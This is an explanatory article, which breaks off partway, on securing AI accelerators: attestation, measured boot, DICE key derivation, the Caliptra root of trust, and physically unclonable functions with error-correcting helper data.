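# Hardware roots of trust, physically unclonable functions and attestation for AI accelerators

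## What must an AI accelerator prove, and to whom?

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used for the heavy arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and servers do similar work. Companies that train or run large models often rent these chips, so their models and private data end up on machines that somebody else owns and runs. Hardware security for accelerators aims to let renters check these machines instead of having to trust the owner. The chip carries a secret that software cannot copy and uses it to sign a description of its own identity and firmware, which a remote party checks before sending models or private data. Manufacturers can burn the secret into fuses or derive it from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output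 differs from chip to chip because of random manufacturing differences.

A lab that has trained a model may want to run it on a cloud operator's GPUs, where the lab's customers will send their prompts. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's server processors, compares renting a cloud machine to renting a flat, where the tenant expects the landlord to stay out of the cupboards. But an ordinary cloud machine typically has nothing in its hardware to stop the operator from looking at a customer's data.

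### Inside the server

The operator's server contains ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied NVIDIA's protections on a machine with two 84-core AMD CPUs and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The host CPUs run the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines for customers. On an unprotected server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine.

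The lab's weights would reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its expansion cards, and be stored in memory inside the GPU's package. GPUs that share a large model pass data among themselves over separate links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. The motherboard also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer with its own network connection. Technicians use it to open a virtual desktop, replace firmware or cut the power remotely. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns of catastrophic effects if an attacker gains that access.

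Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network doesn't protect them while the GPU is using them. As Gu and colleagues point out, code and data have to be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. The PCIe link is exposed too. Engineers routinely put bus analysers between a CPU and a card to debug new hardware, and the same instrument would record a tenant's data. Earlier researchers had shown that snooping on memory and PCIe traffic could be enough to reconstruct a deep learning model.

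### What there is to steal or spoil

The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and anyone who copies them has effectively copied the model. Customers' prompts, the model's answers and any training data can be just as sensitive. The computation must also be correct, which is easier to overlook. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues list ways to corrupt a job without copying anything: swapping the input data, injecting code, reordering tasks and replaying an outdated result. An attacker could also route the job to software that emulates an accelerator and lets its owner watch everything, so a lab that cannot tell the emulator from a real H100 would expose its weights.

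NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties. The model owner, here the lab, fears that the operator's administrators will extract the weights. The operator cannot trust the lab's software, which could be used to break out of its virtual machine. The data owners, here the lab's customers, distrust both, because the lab could misuse their prompts and the operator could read them.

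All three parties in this triangle end up trusting a fourth, the chip maker, because when the operator is under suspicion, only the company that made the silicon can vouch for it. That arrangement is weaker when the operator designs its own chips, as cloud companies increasingly do. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, counts the separation between vendor and operator as a safeguard against collusion. Customers of a cloud company that uses its own chips don't have that safeguard.

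Before the lab releases its weights, it needs evidence that the machine receiving them has a genuine chip from a known maker, running known firmware with its protections switched on. The evidence must be recent, and the key to the weights must reach only that machine.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies of a firmware image are identical. In this field, a measurement is a hash that the machine records of firmware, software, settings or data before using them.

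Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key produces a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. An accelerator signs its reports with a private attestation key.

A public key alone doesn't tell the lab who holds it. A certificate, a short document signed by someone else, links the key to its holder by naming both. The signer may also have a certificate, signed one level up, and so on until the chain ends at a root key that the checker already holds and has decided to trust. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, AMD runs a service that supplies such certificates for the keys in its server processors and signs them only for authentic AMD parts.

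Authenticated encryption protects messages between two parties who share a secret key. The sender encrypts each message and attaches a tag computed from the encrypted text and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, a standard scheme of this kind, with a 256-bit key. Each message also gets its own 96-bit number, which both sides track with a counter, so identical messages encrypt differently. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker can't successfully resend a recorded message because the receiver's counter has already advanced. Unlike a signature, a tag proves nothing to an outsider, because either holder of the shared key could have made it.

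A nonce is a number used only once. The lab picks an unpredictable one and sends it to the chip, which must include it in the report before signing. A copy of last month's report then fails the check because it contains the wrong number.

### What the checks rest on

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that users must trust without checking and from which all other checks start. Boot code can measure firmware, and firmware can measure the operating system, but there is always some first part that nothing measures. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January 2023 as RFC 9334, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the root of trust is on the chip itself, together with a key in fuses. Secure boot, which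 refuses unsigned firmware, and DICE, which derives a new secret at each boot stage, both build on a root of trust.

The trusted computing base is a wider notion that covers everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the hypervisor and the people who run the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, removes them by using hardware to isolate a region of the machine from everything else, including the operator's software. Recent server CPUs can isolate a whole virtual machine this way, making it a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. For TDX, Intel includes its CPU hardware, a few signed Intel modules and the small enclave that signs attestation reports in the trusted computing base. It excludes the BIOS, the hypervisor, attached devices and the platform's administrators.

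NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) to the GPU. This further enlarges the trusted computing base because the CVM has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

### One report, from chip to decision

Attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and measurements, made for someone else to check. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the roles involved. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the verdict. Two other roles support the verifier. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably, and a reference value provider supplies the known good measurements with which the verifier compares the report.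 In one of the RFC's use cases, which is close to the lab's, a manufacturer puts an encrypted machine learning model in the devices it sells and releases the key only after a device has passed attestation, so that even the device's owner cannot see the model.

For the lab, the exchange could follow the reference design that NVIDIA publishes:

1. Software in the CVM asks the lab's key broker, the relying party, for the key that unlocks the weights. The broker can answer with a nonce.
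2. The software collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends them to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which is the verifier. The verifier follows the certificates up to the makers' root keys, checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values. For the GPU it can delegate the work to NVIDIA's own attestation service.
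4. If the verdict is good and satisfies the broker's policy, the broker releases the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

AMD's attestation report has a 512-bit field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The machine can generate a new key pair and put a hash of the public key in that field, and the broker can then encrypt the secret to that public key. Without this link between the report and the key, the operator could relay a genuine report from a protected machine and receive the key to the weights on an unprotected one.

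In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier, as an employer might contact an applicant's old school. In their passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier itself, receives a signed result and shows it to as many relying parties as it needs to. NVIDIA's design combines elements of both, since the broker obtains the verdict and then gives the CVM a token to use when requesting the secret.

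A pass is only limited evidence that a chip is secure. The nonce shows that the chip signed after the lab's request, but the chip may have taken the measurements long before, such as at startup, and its state can change a moment after the signature. A matching hash shows that the software is the version the verifier expected. Judging whether that version deserves trust takes audits and published code, as the Trusted Computing Group stresses, and attestation does not catch bugs in the lab's own application. The result affects security only if it unlocks or blocks something. False failures are expensive too, because AI supercomputers have almost no spare parts and one wrong failure signal can put hardware worth millions out of use.

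A maker's endorsement can cover every genuine chip it has sold, wherever the chip is now. Physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so some verifiers accept only particular devices that they know to be on secure premises.

### Four levels of attacker

Attackers differ in how close they get to the chip. A remote attacker can work only through software, for example by exploiting a hypervisor bug or renting a virtual machine on the same server. A malicious host administrator controls the server itself. Gu and colleagues assume one who can replace the boot firmware, the hypervisor and the GPU's firmware, work through the baseboard management controller, and move a GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another. Someone with brief physical access can open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory and observes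 or alters the traffic. An attacker with a laboratory can strip the chip's packaging and probe the wiring inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

| Attacker | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Malicious host administrator | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Brief physical access | Offline analysis of memory chips in scope; attacks on the live memory bus out | Offline analysis and simple corruption of memory in scope; replay and interposers out | "Basic" attacks in scope, including PCIe and memory interposers |
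| Laboratory that opens the chip | Out of scope | No defence listed | Out of scope |

The vendors agree about which software to distrust. AMD's earlier designs assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. With SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) began to treat it as malicious, along with the BIOS, the drivers and every attached device. Some gaps remain, since AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent side-channel attacks on the CPU's internal structures, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing.

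NVIDIA's threat model does not match those of the CPU vendors on physical access. In their NVIDIA white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the server's main memory, must not leak data or code. But the paper leaves the protection of main memory to the CPU vendors, who do not promise that much. When researchers broke into encrypted DDR5 memory with an interposer, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise left the company's earlier exclusion in place. So NVIDIA's goal for main memory seems to hold only as far as the underlying CPU allows. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists patches from December 2025 for a different physical attack, even though that attack was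 also out of scope.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. This is a strong objection for the lab, because a dishonest administrator probably has a badge for the building and can easily reach the rack. Intel (2025) answers that relying parties should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and that owners can use the certificates they hold to show which platforms they control. This is reasonable advice for a lab that trusts the operator's company and fears a thief, but it helps much less if the company is the adversary.

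None of the three vendors promises availability to the tenant. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines run, so the operator can refuse to start the lab's CVM, disconnect its network or switch off the GPU. Intel states that TDX does not aim to protect virtual machines against denial of service. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control and end a guest without its consent. NVIDIA's encryption keys disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets, so an operator who shuts down the system should gain no weights, but the lab's customers still lose their service.

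## How does a chip build its identity from one secret?

When an accelerator powers on, it first runs boot code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after the chip is made. The chip also has a bank of fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore. Some of these fuses hold a secret random number that no other chip has. The chip needs to store only this secret, because it can recompute its identity keys from it at every start.

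### Secure boot and measured boot

A chip starts in stages. The boot code loads a small piece of firmware, which loads a larger one, and so on up to the software the chip runs in normal operation.

With secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature and halts if it is missing or wrong. This keeps unsigned code off the chip, but it gives a distant lab no evidence, because a machine with secure boot switched off can look the same from outside. Secure boot also accepts every correctly signed release, including older ones with well-known vulnerabilities. A counter stored in fuses can block the oldest releases, but the lab still can't tell which of the others is running.

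With measured boot, each stage hashes the next and records the hash before running it. The lab can later ask for a signed copy of the record and withhold its weights if it finds an unknown hash. But measured boot doesn't stop malicious firmware from running, and that firmware can damage the machine or steal data already on it before anyone checks the record.

### A record that firmware cannot rewrite

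If the chip kept its measurements in ordinary memory, malicious firmware could replace its own hash with a good one. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip common in PCs and servers, prevents this with special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to such a register. It can only extend the register by this rule:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

H is a hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero. The boot code hashes the bootloader, gets the measurement m1 and extends the register to r1 = H(0 || m1). The bootloader then hashes the main firmware, gets m2 and extends the register to r2 = H(r1 || m2). The same two measurements in the opposite order would give a different result.

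Even if the main firmware is malicious, its hash is in the register before its first instruction runs. The firmware can extend the register further, but to return it to r2, the firmware would need a measurement that hashes to that value, and nobody has a practical way to find one.

One register value can represent dozens of measurements, so the machine also keeps a log of them. The log needs no protection because a verifier recalculates the register value from the log's entries and compares it with the signed value. If someone has edited the log, the two values won't match.

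The same rule can track updates. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, can replace its main firmware without a restart. Its design specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, considers three firmware versions, A, B and C, where B has a known flaw. One device updates from A to B to C, and another updates directly from A to C. Both now run C, but on the first device B may have tampered with data that C inherited. Caliptra therefore keeps one register for the current firmware and another for all firmware run since power-on. The first register is the same on both devices. The second is H(H(H(0 || A) || B) || C) on the device that ran B and H(H(0 || A) || C) on the other, so a verifier can reject the device that ran B.

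### DICE puts the measurement into the key

A TPM signs its registers with a key that does not depend on them. DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, makes the key itself depend on the firmware. The standard, Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), is for designers whose components have no access to a TPM. It starts from a unique device secret (UDS), usually the number in the fuses, and gives two formulas for combining it with the first firmware:

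`H(UDS || H(firmware))` or `HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))`

HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, is the stronger choice because it gives as many bits of security as the hash has, while the plain hash gives about half as many. Either method produces a new secret, which the standard calls the compound device identifier. Nobody can work back from it to the device secret.

Before the firmware starts, the boot code erases every trace of the device secret from memory and locks access to the secret until the next reset. Firmware that could read the secret could compute the compound identifier of any other firmware and impersonate that firmware.

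The step can repeat at every later stage, with the current stage's secret in place of the device secret:

`next secret = F(current secret, H(next stage))`

F is a one-way function such as HMAC. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the standard leaves open, adds the configuration, the authority that approved the code, and the operating mode, such as normal or debug, to the code hashed at each step. Each stage must destroy or lock its own secret before the next one runs.

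Each secret also seeds a key pair, and the same secret always gives the same pair. With its private key, a stage signs a certificate that contains the next stage's public key and measurements. Take a chip with a bootloader, main firmware and an application, and change one byte of the main firmware:

| Stage | Code | Secret and key pair | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Same | Same | Same |
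| Main firmware | One byte differs | New, because the hash of the code is new | New key and new hash; signature from the same bootloader key |
| Application | Same | New, because the firmware's secret is new | New key but the same hash; signature from the new firmware key |

The application gets a new identity even though its own code hasn't changed. All the signatures are still valid. DICE certifies malicious firmware just as it certifies good firmware, but the certificate contains the malicious firmware's own hash, and that firmware cannot compute the keys of the version it replaced. A verifier that checked only the signatures and not the hashes would accept the malicious firmware.

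If a bug leaks a stage's secret, the Trusted Computing Group recommends updating the firmware, which produces a new secret. An attacker with the leaked secret can still sign as the old version, so verifiers also have to remove the old hash from their reference values. The standard lets manufacturers update the DICE code itself through a secure process. Those updates normally leave the compound identifier unchanged, and customers have to accept them without proof.

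If a chip's keys change with every patch, the chip can't read files it encrypted before an update. Pigweed solves this with a second secret, made only from inputs that stay the same across updates. Caliptra has a ladder of keys, one for each security version of the firmware. Applying a one-way function to the key for version 8 gives the key for version 7. New firmware can therefore read old data, but an attacker who reinstalls version 7 can't compute the key for version 8.

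### Caliptra 2.1 from fuses to certificates

Caliptra is a small block of circuitry and code designed for chip makers to build into larger chips, including data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD develop it together. Version 2.0 takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its chain of certificates in under 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025).

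The fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed. When the chip starts from power-off, the hardware decrypts the seed into a key vault, a store that the cryptographic circuits can use but software cannot read. It then clears the decryption key and its working copy of the fuse values. Someone who reads the fuses under a microscope gets only the encrypted seed. But the decryption key may be the same in every chip of a model. CHIPS Alliance warns that secrets shared in this way lose all their value within several quarters, because an attacker can extract them by taking one chip apart, and the loss of one chip will go unnoticed. It prefers each chip to make its own decryption key with a PUF.

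The rest follows the DICE pattern, with five levels of keys:

| Key | What goes into it | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The device secret and a fixed label | The chip vendor, during manufacture |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | The initial identity's secret and random data that the owner can add | The initial identity key |
| First-firmware key | The local identity's secret, the first firmware's hash, the vendor's and owner's signing keys, the version number, and the debug state | The local identity key |
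| Runtime-firmware key | The first firmware's secret and the hash of the runtime firmware | The first-firmware key |
| Leaf keys | The runtime firmware's secret, the update history, and measurements of the rest of the chip | The runtime-firmware key |

By the time a leaf key signs the verifier's nonce, the higher private keys are gone. Under the boot code specification, also part of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM clears the device secret as soon as it has derived the initial identity from it. The ROM clears the initial identity's private key after signing the local certificate, and the local identity's private key after signing the first-firmware certificate. Caliptra cannot replace its first firmware without a restart because that would require keeping those keys available while updatable code is running.

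Caliptra also clears its secrets and switches to a well-known debug value before the debug port opens, because an engineer using the port could read the chip's internal registers. An unlocked chip therefore can't sign with its production identity.

### What the surrounding chip must supply

Caliptra depends on the chip around it for memory, fuses and a physical noise source for random numbers (CHIPS Alliance slides, 2025). The surrounding chip must also prevent any updatable code from reading the secret fuses.

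Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip most of all for accurate measurements. In what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, the surrounding chip's boot code hashes that chip's firmware and sends the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them but cannot check whether they are accurate. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but leaves the mitigation column for that entry empty. The GPU maker's boot code therefore remains part of the trusted computing base for a GPU that uses Caliptra in passive mode.

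Caliptra 2.0 added a second arrangement, subsystem mode, which narrows this gap. In this mode, Caliptra receives the firmware for the chip's control processor, hashes it, and checks the hash against a signed list before sending the hardware signal that lets the firmware run. It can authorise the chip's remaining firmware in the same way, but each chip maker has to build the circuits that respond to the signal.

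### Two signatures on every firmware image

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the chip vendor and the chip's owner, so neither can install new firmware alone. The vendor's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner approved the update.

Public keys take up a lot of space, so the fuses hold only their hashes and the firmware image contains the keys themselves. The ROM first checks that the vendor's and owner's keys match the fuses and that nobody has revoked the vendor's key. It then verifies both signatures on a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hashes of the two firmware parts, so the signatures cover the whole image. Finally, the ROM compares the image's security version with a counter in the fuses and rejects the image if its version is lower, even if its signatures are valid. The counter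 supports at least 64 steps, and owners or vendors who manage old versions another way can disable it.

If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts any owner key that comes with the image. The hash of that key still goes into the first-firmware certificate, where a verifier can see it. In a rented data centre, the owner is usually the cloud operator, so the owner's signature protects the operator from unwanted updates. For protection from the operator, the lab relies instead on the vendor's signature and the measurements.

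### Why Caliptra added post-quantum signatures

Caliptra's original signature scheme, ECDSA, is based on elliptic curves. An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from its public key, then forge firmware signatures or device certificates. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA-87, which is designed to resist quantum attacks, and Caliptra now certifies its identities under both schemes. Firmware also needs both an ECDSA signature and one from either ML-DSA or LMS (an older scheme built from hash functions), so a forger would have to break two schemes.

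CHIPS Alliance cites CNSA 2.0, US government guidance that set a 2025 target for adopting LMS. Another reason to include LMS is how long the hardware may last. The vendor cannot renew a chip's initial identity, whose certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999. Nor can a new signature scheme be added to the ROM later, so the chip needs protection against quantum computers before they are able to break older signatures.

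An ML-DSA signature in a Caliptra firmware image takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an ECDSA signature. When CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025, it also cited "harvest-now, decrypt-later" attacks, in which someone records encrypted traffic today and waits for a quantum computer to read it. These attacks threaten encryption more than signatures, and Caliptra uses ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, to protect against them.

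### Inside the chip or beside it

A server maker can instead put the root of trust in a separate chip on the motherboard. TPMs are often built this way, as are the controllers that check a server's firmware before it starts. The wiring is the weak point, because firmware usually sits in a flash memory chip that communicates over a simple bus called SPI. An attacker with an interposer on that bus could show clean firmware to the security chip and send different firmware to the processor. CHIPS Alliance says a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate chip's checks in this way. A root of trust inside the accelerator measures the code after it has arrived, so the attacker would have to get inside the chip itself. An integrated root of trust such as Caliptra is also harder to spy on, because its faint electrical signals are mixed with those of a much larger chip.

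According to Linaro, a separate TPM chip adds cost, takes up board space, and enlarges the trusted computing base if boot code in ROM has to communicate with it.

In passive mode, Caliptra can detect bad firmware but leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the system, such as a separate security chip on the board. CHIPS Alliance argues that this loses nothing, because an attacker with physical access can easily block a recovery wherever it happens. Caliptra also relies on an outside device, such as a TPM, to store secrets that should unlock only when the firmware is in a particular state.

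### What happens in the factory

Every certificate described so far depends on the first one, so the factory must ensure that each chip holds a secret nobody else has and that the vendor signs the public key belonging to that chip.

The secret can come from inside or outside the chip. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's boot code can draw 512 random bits from an internal generator and write them to the fuses. A vendor can also generate the seed on an external machine, but then has to trust that the machine deletes it. Pigweed describes a compromise in which the chip combines internal randomness, perhaps from a PUF, with a number that the factory injects. A thief who copied the injected numbers would still lack the other input to each secret.

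Next, the chip derives its initial identity and produces a certificate request containing the public key. Factory equipment reads the request through the debug port and passes it to the vendor's signing machine, which returns the certificate. To avoid having a signing authority in the factory, a vendor can prepare secrets and certificates elsewhere and inject them together, or store a hash of each public key and let an online authority issue certificates on demand.

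A dishonest or breached factory could keep a copy of a chip's secret, or burn the same secret into several chips so that one certificate fits them all. It could also replace a chip's certificate request with its own, so that the vendor signs a key that exists only on the attacker's computer. The attacker could then pass that computer off as a genuine accelerator with perfect firmware, and the lab would send it the weights. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not prevent such a swap. In later versions, the chip uses a vendor secret in the hardware to compute an authentication tag, which it adds to the request. The tag helps only if the factory does not know that secret.

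Attackers elsewhere in the supply chain have practically unlimited time with a chip. They can disturb its voltage or clock until it makes an error they can exploit, or measure its power consumption while it handles secrets. CHIPS Alliance gives priority to attacks that leave the chip intact, because the attacker can then return the chip to the supply chain and impersonate it once it is in service. CHIPS Alliance wants the fuses shielded well enough that an attacker can't read them without ruining the chip.

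Caliptra limits the damage from a leaked factory secret by letting a chip's owner add random data, which CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy, to the local identity. When a new chip arrives, the owner can burn up to two 16-byte values into spare fuses in a secure room. After a reset, the chip has a new local identity key that nobody can compute from the factory secret alone. The owner registers the new key and from then on trusts only that one. The owner has to make sure the registered key comes from the chip in the room, because a thief with the factory secret could sign a false one. Field entropy doesn't help if someone steals the fuse data later, for example while the chip is away for repair.

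A lab that rents the chip benefits only indirectly, because the cloud operator keeps the list of registered keys. The lab needs access to that list and a reason to trust it. If the lab checks only the vendor's certificates, it will accept a false local identity, because the signature made with the stolen initial key is valid.

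## How does a physically unclonable function make a key?

A secret stored in fuses stays on the chip even when the power is off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets the chip measure its secret each time it starts instead of storing it. But each measurement differs slightly, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs a way to correct the errors without revealing the secret.

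### Why chips from one mask differ

Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a mask, a kind of stencil. Chips from the same mask share a design, but their transistors and wires are never exactly alike, because temperature and pressure vary during production. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, put the random variation in signal delays at 5% or more. Chip makers try to reduce this variation because it limits how densely they can pack components, but the relative differences tend to grow as components shrink. The paper calls a physically unclonable function (PUF) "manufacturer resistant" if even its maker cannot feasibly produce two identical ones.

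### Three circuits that turn the differences into bits

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is fast memory found inside most chips. Each cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The loop has two stable states, one for each value of the bit. Its transistors switch at slightly different voltages, so one side of the loop is always slightly stronger. When the power comes on, before anything is written to the cell, it usually settles on the stronger side. If the two sides are nearly equal, electrical noise determines the result. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, while a few vary unpredictably.

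A ring oscillator is a closed loop of inverters in which a signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its frequency depends on the delays of its gates. The chip has many rings with the same design and gets one bit by comparing two of them to see which is faster. With 256 rings there are 32,640 possible pairs but far fewer independent bits. If ring A is faster than B and B is faster than C, comparing A with C adds no information. The order of 256 rings from fastest to slowest contains at most log2(256!) bits, or about 1,684.

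In an arbiter PUF, a pulse splits and travels down two delay lines with matching layouts. The lines run through a series of switches, often 64 or 128, and each switch either passes the two signals straight through or swaps them. A latch at the end outputs one bit that depends on which signal arrives first. The switch settings are the challenge and the bit is the response. With 64 switches, there are 2^64 challenges.

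All three circuits compare two matching parts of the same chip. A rise in temperature affects both parts in much the same way, so most of its effect cancels out.

### Weak PUFs for keys, strong PUFs for authentication

*Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, a 2014 tutorial by Herder, Yu and colleagues, divides PUFs by the number of challenges they accept. A weak PUF accepts only a few. "Weak" refers to the number of responses, not the level of security. Ring oscillators and SRAM are both weak PUFs. SRAM is the extreme case, because the only challenge is to switch it on. Designers use its response to make keys, and the response must stay secret because anyone who learns it can imitate the chip.

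A strong PUF, such as the arbiter, accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses in a reasonable time. It can prove a chip's identity without any cryptographic circuits:

1. Before the chip ships, the verifier sends it random challenges and stores the responses in a secret table.
2. Later, the verifier sends one of these challenges to the chip in the field.
3. The verifier accepts the chip if the new response is close enough to the stored one, and never uses that pair again.

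Authentication with a strong PUF tolerates a few wrong bits, so it often needs no error correction. However, the verifier must have had access to the chip beforehand and must keep a secret table for each chip, and attackers can train models to predict the responses of simple arbiter PUFs. A weak PUF better suits a lab that rents accelerators it has never handled, because it produces a private key, and the lab can check the matching certificate without a table of secrets.

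### Uniqueness and reliability

Uniqueness and reliability are both measured using the Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two strings of bits differ. Uniqueness is the average distance between the responses of different chips, ideally 50%, as for unrelated random strings. Reliability depends on the distance between repeated readings of one chip, which should be close to 0%.

*PUFs* (Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues) compared five designs on 96 chips, each containing all five, at temperatures from −40 to +85 °C. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested two closely related microcontrollers, with 14 boards of each.

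| Source | Circuit | Between readings of one chip | Between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenbeisser and colleagues | SRAM | Under 10% in all conditions | 50% |
| Katzenbeisser and colleagues | Ring oscillator | Under 10% in all conditions | 50% |
| Herder and colleagues | Arbiter | About 10% | About 50% |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | SRAM, two models | 3.9% and 4.2% at 25 °C; 5.4% and 7.7% at 50 °C | Close to 50% |

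The noisiest reading from Zeinzinger and colleagues differed from its reference by 11.4%. They took the references at 25 °C, and the noise rose when the boards were warmer or colder. A designer therefore has to plan for the largest temperature difference between the factory and the field. Zeinzinger and colleagues built a key generator that could correct 5 wrong bits in 128, and it worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C. When it could correct 8 bits, it worked at all three temperatures.

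Responses can be partly predictable even when the distance between chips is near 50%. Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch (2023), in *PUF for the Commons*, read the SRAM of 708 identical microcontrollers and calculated, for each memory position, the share of chips that started with a 1. The shares clustered around 40% and 60%. Two chips differ at such a position 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), close to the ideal 50%, but an attacker who has measured enough chips of that model can guess the bit correctly 60% of the time. Earlier SRAM studies, with at most 144 devices, were too small to measure this well.

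The arbiters that Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested did worse. If two challenges differ only in the last bit, the signals take the same route through 63 of the 64 stages, so one response usually reveals the other.

### Correcting the errors with public data

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. The simplest is a repetition code, which sends each bit several times and lets the receiver take a majority vote. The valid strings are called codewords, and a 7-fold repetition code has two of them, 0000000 and 1111111.

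A PUF response is random and almost never a codeword, so the code-offset construction stores the difference between the response and a codeword. It computes this difference with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. XORing a string with the same second string twice returns the original.

At enrolment, which happens once, the chip reads its response X and picks a random secret S:

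`C = Encode(S)`
`W = X ⊕ C`
`key = H(S)`

C is the codeword for S, H is a hash function, and W is the helper data. The chip stores W and erases everything else. At each later start it takes a new reading X', which equals X ⊕ e, where e marks the wrong bits:

`X' ⊕ W = (X ⊕ e) ⊕ (X ⊕ C) = C ⊕ e`

The result is the old codeword with some errors in it. If the errors are few enough, the chip uses the code to correct them and recover S, then hashes S to get the same key as before.

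For example, a secret bit of 1 has the codeword 1111111, and the seven cells start as 0110110. Their XOR, 1001001, is the helper data. At the next start, the third cell flips, so the cells read 0100110. XORing this with the helper data gives 1101111, and the majority vote returns 1.

An attacker who finds the helper data 1001001 knows that the cells are either 0110110, with a secret bit of 1, or 1001001, with a secret bit of 0. If every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, both cases are equally likely, so the attacker has learned nothing about the secret bit.

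*Fuzzy Extractors* defines the general form of this method. A fuzzy extractor has two procedures. The first takes a reading and outputs a secret string and public helper data. The second takes the helper data and a new reading, and returns the same string if the two readings differ in at most a set number of positions. The secret must look almost perfectly random even to someone who has the helper data.

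Helper data reveals something about the response. In the example, seven unknown cells become one unknown bit. In general, a code that turns k bits into n leaves at most k secret bits for every n bits the PUF supplies. Ganji and Tajik (2020), in *Physically Unclonable Functions and AI*, warn that helper data inevitably leaks information about the responses, while Synopsys' *What is a Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)?* says it reveals nothing about the key. Both can be true, provided the response is random enough.

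### How many cells a 256-bit key needs

Suppose that each cell has a 10% chance of reading wrongly, independently of the others. Without correction, a 256-bit key would practically never come out right. A 7-fold repetition code fails on a bit when at least four of its seven cells are wrong:

`35 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^3 + 21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.0027`

The chip recovers its key only if all 256 bits are correct. With an error rate of about 0.27% per bit, the chance of that is 0.9973^256, or about 50%, so the chip would fail to recover its key in about half of its starts.

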